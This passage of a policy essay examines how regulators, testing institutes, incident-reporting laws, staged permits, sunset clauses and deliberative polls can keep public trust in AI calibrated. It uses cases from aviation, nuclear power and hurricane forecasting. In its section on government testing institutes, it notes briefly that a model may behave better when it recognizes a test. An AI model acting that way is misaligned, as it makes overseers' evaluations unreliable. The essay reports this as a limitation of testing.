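| US drug law, 1938 | Mass poisoning | Kept thalidomide off the US market | Still in force, with many amendments |
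| US acid rain program, 1990 | No preceding crisis | Cut pollution more cheaply than expected | Lasted for decades |
| Germany's first nuclear exit plan, about 2000 | No recent accident | No separate estimate of its effects | Weakened after about ten years, largely restored in 2011 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | Accounting scandals | High early costs, better reporting, unclear balance | Mostly intact after ten years, with lighter requirements |
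| Germany's faster nuclear exit, 2011 | Fukushima | Probably more deaths from air pollution | Completed in 2023 |
| More delegation in US aviation, 2018 | Excellent safety record | Little time to measure any effect | Tightened after two years |

In this small group, lawmakers undid two of the three calm decisions and none of the three made in alarm. This is weak evidence in favor of making rules in alarm. The sample is biased because the cases are famous, and the same problem affects decisions after AI incidents. Balleisen and colleagues chose cases in which regulation changed after a crisis, so their book can explain how crises change rules but can't establish how often they do or whether calmer governments do better.

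Critics of hasty rules usually also assume that a better rule would have arrived soon. Suppose a hasty rule gives society 60 units of benefit a year and a more careful one would give 100. Over 20 years, the hasty rule provides 1,200 units. If lawmakers reject it and the careful rule then has a 5% chance of passing each year, waiting provides only about 780 on average, because the careful rule may come late or never. The chance would have to be about 10% a year for waiting to be equally good. This reasoning doesn't justify a rule that is worse than no rule, as Germany's faster phase-out may have been. The comparison also changes if lawmakers can pass the hasty rule now and improve it later.

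Governments could make the comparison easier by introducing rules in stages. The size limit in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act let researchers compare similar companies on either side of it. The EU's staggered deadlines for high-risk AI offer a similar chance, since only some organizations will have to comply for about eight months. But the two groups use AI for different purposes, so the test won't be perfect.

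### What carries over to AI

The difference between visible and hidden harm applies to AI as well as nuclear power. If a government bans a medical AI after a patient's death, doctors may miss illnesses it would have caught, but few families will know the ban was to blame. A regulator that counts only the harm done by AI would make the mistake Jarvis and colleagues attribute to Germany.

AI regulators also depend on companies for information, as the FAA depended on Boeing. So will the auditors whom AI companies hire under the voluntary American accord. The 737 MAX case suggests that such auditors are most likely to miss a danger when a company has added something new and has a commercial reason to call it routine.

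The 1938 drug law is a more hopeful precedent for the three AI bills before Congress in December 2026. Even if the bills lapse, debating their details now could leave lawmakers with less to improvise when an accident makes legislation possible. An already debated draft may still be flawed, so its sponsors would still need to compare it with the evidence.

Other lessons carry over less well, because AI changes much faster than reactors do. Germany's reactors changed little between 2011 and 2019, so an estimate of their risk stayed useful for years. A rule written after a chatbot's failure may soon apply to models with different abilities and faults. Waiting doesn't solve this, because a careful five-year study of today's chatbots could be out of date by the time it is published.

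Accident data for AI are also much poorer. Nuclear regulators can count the years each reactor has run, and aviation regulators can count flights, so they can estimate how often accidents happen. The AI Incident Database has no count of how often people used the systems. If reports double while use grows fourfold, the rate of reported failures halves, but the public hears about twice as many. Without figures on use, a regulator can't tell whether a rise in reports means AI has become more dangerous.

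Finally, regulators can sometimes reverse a mistake more easily with older technologies than with AI. They grounded the whole 737 MAX fleet within days of the second crash. An AI developer can shut down a service that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded and copied. If Congress passes a rule after such a model causes a disaster, the rule can restrict future releases but can't remove the dangerous copies that people already have.

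## Institutions that keep trust and decisions steady

Nobody can withdraw an AI model once people have copied it, so overseers need to judge systems well both before and after a disaster. Some institutions help by showing people how often a system is right and why it fails. Others settle in advance who will decide, on what evidence and for how long, or try to make officials and voters better informed. The effects of only a few of these institutions have been measured.

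| Institution | How it should help | Evidence of its effect | Use in AI by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine scoring | Shows how often a system is right | Detailed records, but no comparison group | Hurricane forecasting |
| Accident investigation and incident reporting | Explains failures and warns others | Decades of use in aviation, effect hard to isolate | Reporting laws in three US states |
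| Testing institutes | Find faults before users do | Mostly argument | Voluntary tests in Britain and the US |
| Insulated risk experts | Resist sudden pressure | Mostly argument | Mostly proposals |
| Staged permission | Limits the harm from a wrong decision | Case reports | Driverless cars |
| Expiry clauses | Force a second look at a law | Studies with mixed results | Utah's AI law |
| International expert report | Gives governments a common set of facts | Argument | Two full editions |
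| Deliberative polls | Let citizens learn before they judge | Measured changes in opinion | Several trials |

### Scoring every forecast

Hurricane forecasting is a clear example of trust in AI growing along with measured performance. Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position and wind speed up to five days ahead. After each season, it compares the forecasts with its best reconstruction of what the storms did. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) scores the 240 forecasts that the center issued for Atlantic storms in 2025. Anyone can look up the errors of individual Atlantic forecasts back to 1970 in the center's *Forecast Verification* (2026).

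Some storms are harder to predict than others, so the center also calculates a forecast's skill:

skill = 100% × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline for a storm's position is a simple model that uses the storm's current motion and the behavior of past storms, but no information about the current atmosphere. If the baseline misses by 200 miles and the official forecast by 60, the forecast's skill is 70%.

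In the 2025 season, the center's errors in predicting Atlantic storms' wind speeds 60 hours or more ahead were 40% to 50% larger than their average over the previous five years. But the baseline's errors had grown by up to 90%, because an unusually large share of the forecasts involved storms that strengthened rapidly. The center's skill therefore stayed close to its record, though someone who saw only its own errors might have concluded that the forecasters had got much worse. The center still reported that it had missed its official target for wind speed two days ahead, with an average error of 13.7 knots against a goal of 10.

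The National Hurricane Center first used the new AI weather models in live operations in 2025. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that staff tested the models with partners before using them for any operational decision, and then consulted them alongside older tools. He praises the models' early forecasts of Hurricane Melissa but declines to judge a model by one success or failure.

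The scores supported greater reliance on AI. In 2025 Google DeepMind's model slightly beat the official position forecasts for Atlantic storms from 12 to 72 hours ahead, and it beat those for Pacific storms from 48 to 120 hours ahead. The model had missed the first storms of the season in both oceans, but Cangialosi and colleagues compared it with the official forecasts only on cases that both had forecast. It was still ahead of the center's position forecasts in early September 2026, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

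Public scores also let outsiders check the center's claims about itself. Hogsett says the official forecast surpasses any individual model. That was broadly true over the three seasons to 2025, but in 2025 DeepMind's model beat the official forecast at several ranges, according to the center's own figures.

The example can't prove that scoring kept forecasters' trust steady, since nobody has compared the center with a similar agency that keeps no scores. Forecasters also learn within five days how accurate a hurricane forecast was, while an employer that uses AI to screen job applicants never learns how well the rejected ones would have worked.

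Rare disasters are even harder to score. If a system has been used *n* times without a disaster, its disaster rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. An overseer would need about three million uses without a disaster to rule out a rate above one in a million, and the developer may well replace the model before then.

### Learning from accidents and near misses

When failures are too rare to yield useful statistics, overseers can still study each one closely. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

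The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names and can't punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

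A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It can't make rules or fine anyone, and people who sue for damages can't use its conclusions about the cause as evidence. It also didn't approve the aircraft, so it has no earlier decision to defend.

Both institutions should make trust more accurate by identifying the causes of failures. If investigators find that a faulty sensor caused a plane crash, airlines can check which other planes have that sensor and keep flying the rest. Similarly, if an investigator traced a chatbot's false answers to an outdated database, other products built on the same model could stay in use.

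American airline travel became far safer after the 1970s, but engines, training and collision warnings also improved, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from reporting and investigation. We can't tell from the number of voluntary reports either, because a rise may mean that people are making more mistakes or that they are more willing to admit them. A regulator can still miss a danger that a manufacturer hides, as happened with the 737 MAX.

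The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has proposed a national algorithms safety board modeled on the agencies that investigate aviation accidents. Such a board would need records of what users asked and exactly which version of the model answered, much as crash investigators need flight recorders. Storing those records would cost money and put users' privacy at risk. Speed would also be a problem, because a full accident investigation often takes a year or more. Publishing the known facts within weeks, as aviation investigators usually do, would help officials who can't wait for the final report.

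Protection from punishment could also shield reckless companies. Aviation limits this risk by protecting individuals who report honest mistakes. A similar policy for AI could protect an engineer who reports a fault without protecting an executive who knew about it and released the model anyway.

### Reporting and audit laws in three states

California, New York and Illinois have made incident reports compulsory for developers of the most advanced models.

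| State | In force | Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | Yearly independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 1, 2026 | 15 days | Not required |
| New York | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | From January 1, 2028 |

California and Illinois both set a shorter deadline for emergencies. California requires a report within 24 hours if someone's death is imminent, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Illinois does the same if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

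These deadlines matter because institutions often act quickly. England dropped its grading algorithm four days after students saw their results, and Italy's regulator issued its order ten days after the ChatGPT breach. A report due within 72 hours would have arrived before either decision, while one due within 15 days could have arrived after both. But a company may not know the cause of a failure after three days, so officials should not treat its first report as complete.

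New York's law created an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, says members of the public will also be able to report incidents to the office. This gives the office a way to learn of failures that a company overlooks or conceals, but it will have to sort serious reports from mistaken ones.

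The laws also reach some models that companies never release. An incident report in New York must state whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of a model, and Illinois will require regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from such use. Outsiders would rarely see an incident of this kind, so protections for employees who report safety concerns are useful. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Illinois law includes these protections and gives employees confidential ways to raise concerns.

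From 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an outside auditor. The auditor must have experience with the safety of advanced models and no financial conflict of interest, and the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. These rules make the audits more credible, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor. The audits also test mainly whether the company complies with the law, so a company with a weak safety framework could follow it and still release a dangerous model.

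Fines may not be large enough to make companies report failures. In Illinois, the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. If reporting a failure would lead customers to cancel $20 million in contracts, a company that considered only the fine would lose less money by concealing the failure, even if the state were certain to find out. Damage to its reputation or the loss of a permit, which Cruise faced in California, might give the company enough reason to report.

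It is too early to know whether these laws steady trust. Auditors uncovered a larger share of corporate frauds after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but they had established accounting rules to work with, and AI auditors have few comparable standards.

### Government testing institutes

A company that must report its failures still has little reason to look for more. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to look for such failures, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its researchers test whether advanced models can help people carry out cyberattacks or develop weapons, and whether people can get around the models' safeguards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar work in the United States.

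The case for these institutes is mostly theoretical. Most companies and agencies can't test an advanced model thoroughly, and a public test result could keep them from merely copying one another's decisions. If a test finds a flaw, the developer can also fix it. But neither benefit is evidence that officials and the public will then trust the system about as much as they should.

These institutes' main weakness is that they depend on developers for early access. An institute that publishes a harsh result may worry that it will get the next model late or not at all. Keeping results private avoids this problem but does little to inform anyone else. Test results can also mislead if a model behaves better when it recognizes a test.

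A trusted institute can do harm by making users careless. Suppose again that a firm receives 1,000 AI outputs worth 5 each, that a check costs 1 and catches every error, and that a missed error costs 50. When 4% of the outputs are wrong, the firm checks them all and keeps 4,000. Then an institute finds a fault, the developer fixes it, and the error rate falls to 3%. If the firm stops checking because the institute approved the system, it loses 1,500 to 30 missed errors and keeps only 3,500. The firm is 500 worse off with the improved system because checking is worthwhile until the error rate falls below 2%.

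How often this happens with AI is unknown. In Longoni and colleagues' experiments, though, people only had to hear that a person would make the final decision for their confidence to be restored. An institute can reduce the danger by publishing error rates for particular tasks and a list of what it did not test, instead of a general seal of approval.

### Protecting officials from sudden pressure

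Good evidence doesn't help much if officials are afraid to act on it. Kuran and Sunstein therefore propose ways to protect American government from availability cascades. A congressional committee would rank risks and have authority over laws and spending, so that members would have to compare a frightening new danger with older ones. Outside scientists would review the evidence for proposed regulations, anonymously if they feared a backlash. A stronger White House office would weigh the costs and benefits of rules and check alarming claims.

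Kuran and Sunstein give an example of such analysis working. When the government considered requiring young children to have their own safety seats on aircraft, an analysis found that the rule would increase deaths by encouraging some families to drive instead of fly. This finding helped defeat the proposal. Kuran and Sunstein also cite an estimate that the government could save another 60,000 lives a year at no extra cost by setting better priorities. That is an estimate of how much perfect priorities might achieve, and it isn't evidence that a new committee would choose them.

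Insulated experts may also ignore people who are right to be alarmed. England's exam regulator had plenty of expertise, but warnings from a school leader and an exam board proved better than its own judgment. Kuran and Sunstein suggest that scientific review would have exposed the flawed 1980 chromosome study at Love Canal sooner. But if the government had then treated the study's rejection as proof of safety and dismissed the residents' fears, it would have missed the excess of premature births that researchers reported later.

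Kuran and Sunstein also want their institutions to draw attention to neglected dangers, and they note that cost-benefit analysis strongly supported removing lead from gasoline. They admit that lobbies would target the risk committee, but hope that publishing its rankings would rouse opposing groups. This seems optimistic for AI, because a few rich companies have a great deal to lose from a strict rule, while the people it would protect are scattered and may not know they are at risk. A ranking would also need estimates of how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. Experts disagree widely about that, so an official number could seem more certain than it is.

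The proposed public risk website is less dangerous because it would leave decisions to others. The site would summarize each risk simply, with more detail available below, and present both sides where scientists disagree. Kuran and Sunstein would prefer that an independent organization run it, on the model of the magazine *Consumer Reports*, because people might suspect a government site of partisanship. The site would also publish anonymous surveys alongside ones that identified respondents, to reveal opinions people were afraid to express.

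A registry of AI products could list which model each product runs on, what caused each known failure and how widely people use it. A school that read about a failed chatbot could find out within minutes whether its own was likely to share the fault. Someone would have to keep the entries current, and companies would have to supply much of the information.

Kuran and Sunstein also cautiously favor laws that let producers sue people who knowingly spread falsehoods about their products. They acknowledge that the threat of a lawsuit could keep people quiet about real hazards. That silence could do serious harm in AI, where employees often know about faults that outsiders can't see.

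### Permission in stages

An institution can allow limited use of an AI system instead of trusting it completely or banning it. It can then widen that use as evidence accumulates, and state beforehand what would lead to a suspension and what would end one. California has separate permits for testing driverless cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and offering them to the public. After the 2023 crash, the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits but still allowed it to test with a safety driver. The Hurricane Center's use of AI models also began with an experimental stage.

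Setting different thresholds for suspension and return can prevent needless reversals. Suppose an agency tests a chatbot on 100 questions each month, and its true error rate stays at 4%. If the agency suspends the chatbot whenever it finds more than four errors and readmits it whenever it finds four or fewer, chance alone will change the chatbot's status about five times a year. If the agency instead suspends it only after finding nine or more errors in a month, the chance of any suspension in a year is only about one in five.

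The more patient rule is slower to detect real trouble. If the chatbot's error rate doubled to 8%, the strict rule would detect the change within a month 91% of the time, compared with 41% for the more patient rule. An agency can accept that delay for a tool that suggests books to students, but not for one that suggests doses of medicine. For a severe failure, the agency would need a separate rule that doesn't wait for a monthly count.

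The evidence from practice is limited to a few cases. Italy's clear conditions helped bring ChatGPT back within a month, but OpenAI could meet them by changing its paperwork and website. A fault in the model itself might have taken much longer to fix. Virginia's 98% standard for facial recognition showed that a clear condition can also be incomplete.

### Laws with an expiry date

Legislators can apply the same idea by writing laws that expire unless renewed. If a law passed in alarm turns out to be a mistake, it lapses unless its supporters win a second vote after the alarm has subsided.

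The second vote often involves little scrutiny. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) examines laws against terrorism and COVID-19. Sixteen sections of the Patriot Act, which the US Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress renewed the act several times after very limited evaluation. Molloy and colleagues also cite an international study by Finn, which found that antiterrorism laws very rarely expire.

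In Israel, by contrast, most of the temporary laws in a study of the country's parliament did expire, according to Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance*. The study nevertheless questions whether temporary laws lead to better regulation. Legislators can let a law lapse or renew it without asking whether it worked.

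Expiry dates may work better when the law also requires a review. In Texas, a state agency evaluates itself, a special commission's staff analyze its performance independently, and the commission holds public hearings before advising legislators, according to the Knee Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026). If legislators don't act, the agency closes. *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, from the Archbridge Institute, a think tank, compares American states and finds the most consistent gains where expiry dates apply to agencies. But it concludes that the dates become symbolic without intensive review and a credible threat of closure. States that review their agencies carefully may also be better governed in other ways, which could explain some of the gains.

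A study for the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, found that legislatures can also use reviews as a bargaining tool against the executive branch. An AI regulator that faced closure every few years might therefore become more careful about evidence, or merely more obedient to powerful legislators.

An expiry clause can also make a bad law easier to pass. *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites earlier research suggesting that laws with such clauses are more likely to pass. In the foreword to Molloy and colleagues' study, the political scientist Philip Norton warns that legislators may take more on trust if they expect a later review. If that review is superficial, nobody has examined the law properly at either stage.

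Utah set its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act to expire in May 2025, but legislators narrowed the act that year and extended it to July 2027. The revision coincided with the deadline, though other pressures may have caused it.

### When delay helps industry

Extra time for review also gives interest groups more time to lobby. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, reluctantly signed a law in May 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI systems. It was due to take effect at the end of June 2026, but the state replaced it with a narrower law before then.

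The evidence that this was an industry victory is mixed. Polis had brought together business, education and consumer-rights advocates, who agreed on a replacement after five months, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. Federal pressure also played a part. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes a presidential order critical of such laws and a federal lawsuit against Colorado's. The court case led to a pause in enforcement because the new bill was likely to replace the law, not because a judge had found the law unconstitutional.

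Who gains from a delay depends on what happens if the talks fail. Companies that dislike the old rules have a reason to compromise if those rules will take effect automatically, but they can keep talking if nothing will. A government that postpones an AI rule to wait for evidence can protect itself by naming the evidence it needs, setting a date and specifying a rule that will apply if there is no agreement by then.

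### A common set of facts

Governments that disagree about policy can still share an assessment of the evidence. After the Bletchley summit, they backed the International AI Safety Report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts help write it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report describes what researchers know and where they disagree, but doesn't recommend particular policies.

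The first edition described an "evidence dilemma", in which acting on early signs of a risk may produce unnecessary or ineffective rules, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed. A neutral account of the evidence can make it harder for politicians to present a disputed forecast as settled or an established danger as imaginary, though it can't resolve the dilemma.

No published study appears to show that officials who read the report make better decisions. An annual assessment can also fall behind a technology that changes every few months, so the report's editors published shorter updates between the two editions. Seeking agreement among many experts may also reduce a minority's well-founded warning to one cautious sentence.

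Whether people believe such an assessment depends on who produces it. In a Swiss survey reported by the university EPFL, 57% of respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly and 42% trusted the Swiss authorities, but only 10% trusted technology companies. These answers are about developing AI rather than assessing its risks, but they suggest that the public would doubt an assessment controlled by companies.

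### What people think after they have studied the question

Most people who answer ordinary polls about AI have had little reason to study it. In a deliberative poll, a sample of the public receives balanced briefings, discusses them in small groups and questions experts, and researchers compare participants' opinions before and after. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on one such poll, in which 1,545 people in four countries discussed chatbots online over a weekend in October 2023. The share who thought AI has a positive impact rose in every country.

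| Thought AI has a positive impact | United States | Germany | Spain | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discussions | 49.8% | 56.4% | 65.8% | 77.6% |
| After the discussions | 54.4% | 61.0% | 74.6% | 81.7% |
| Change in points | +4.6 | +4.6 | +8.8 | +4.1 |

Participants became more enthusiastic but also more aware of bias. The share who agreed that chatbots repeat biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. Someone who becomes more favorable to a technology while learning more about its faults may be moving toward calibrated trust.

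The changes were less than half as large as most of the swings that ordinary polls have recorded among young Americans. Some of the change might have happened without the discussions, so the researchers also surveyed 1,108 people who didn't take part. They had assigned people to the two groups beforehand, but only 39% of those invited to the discussions attended, while 74% of the comparison group completed the final survey. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may also be more open to changing their minds about them.

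*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) also used a comparison group. Participants considered AI for deciding where refugees should live, helping people on welfare find work, and granting parole. After learning about these uses, they were more supportive overall of AI in such decisions.

Deliberation can change many people's opinions without changing the group's average. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Polarization* that researchers should look at how individual opinions move, not only at whether a group becomes more or less divided. If ten people lose an exaggerated fear of AI and ten others lose an exaggerated confidence in it, the average may stay the same even though all twenty now judge AI more accurately.

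Companies have sponsored some of this work, which is a reason for caution. Meta helped run the 2023 event and chose the four countries. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, in a forum whose partners included Meta and Microsoft. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants preferred agents for low-risk tasks but were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. Outside organizations checked the briefing materials for balance, but the sponsors' interest in the topic could still have influenced which questions people discussed.

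Greater support does not by itself show better judgment. In a stronger test, some groups would receive accurate briefings about a reliable system and others about an unreliable one. If deliberation helps people calibrate their trust, support should rise for the reliable system and fall for the unreliable one.
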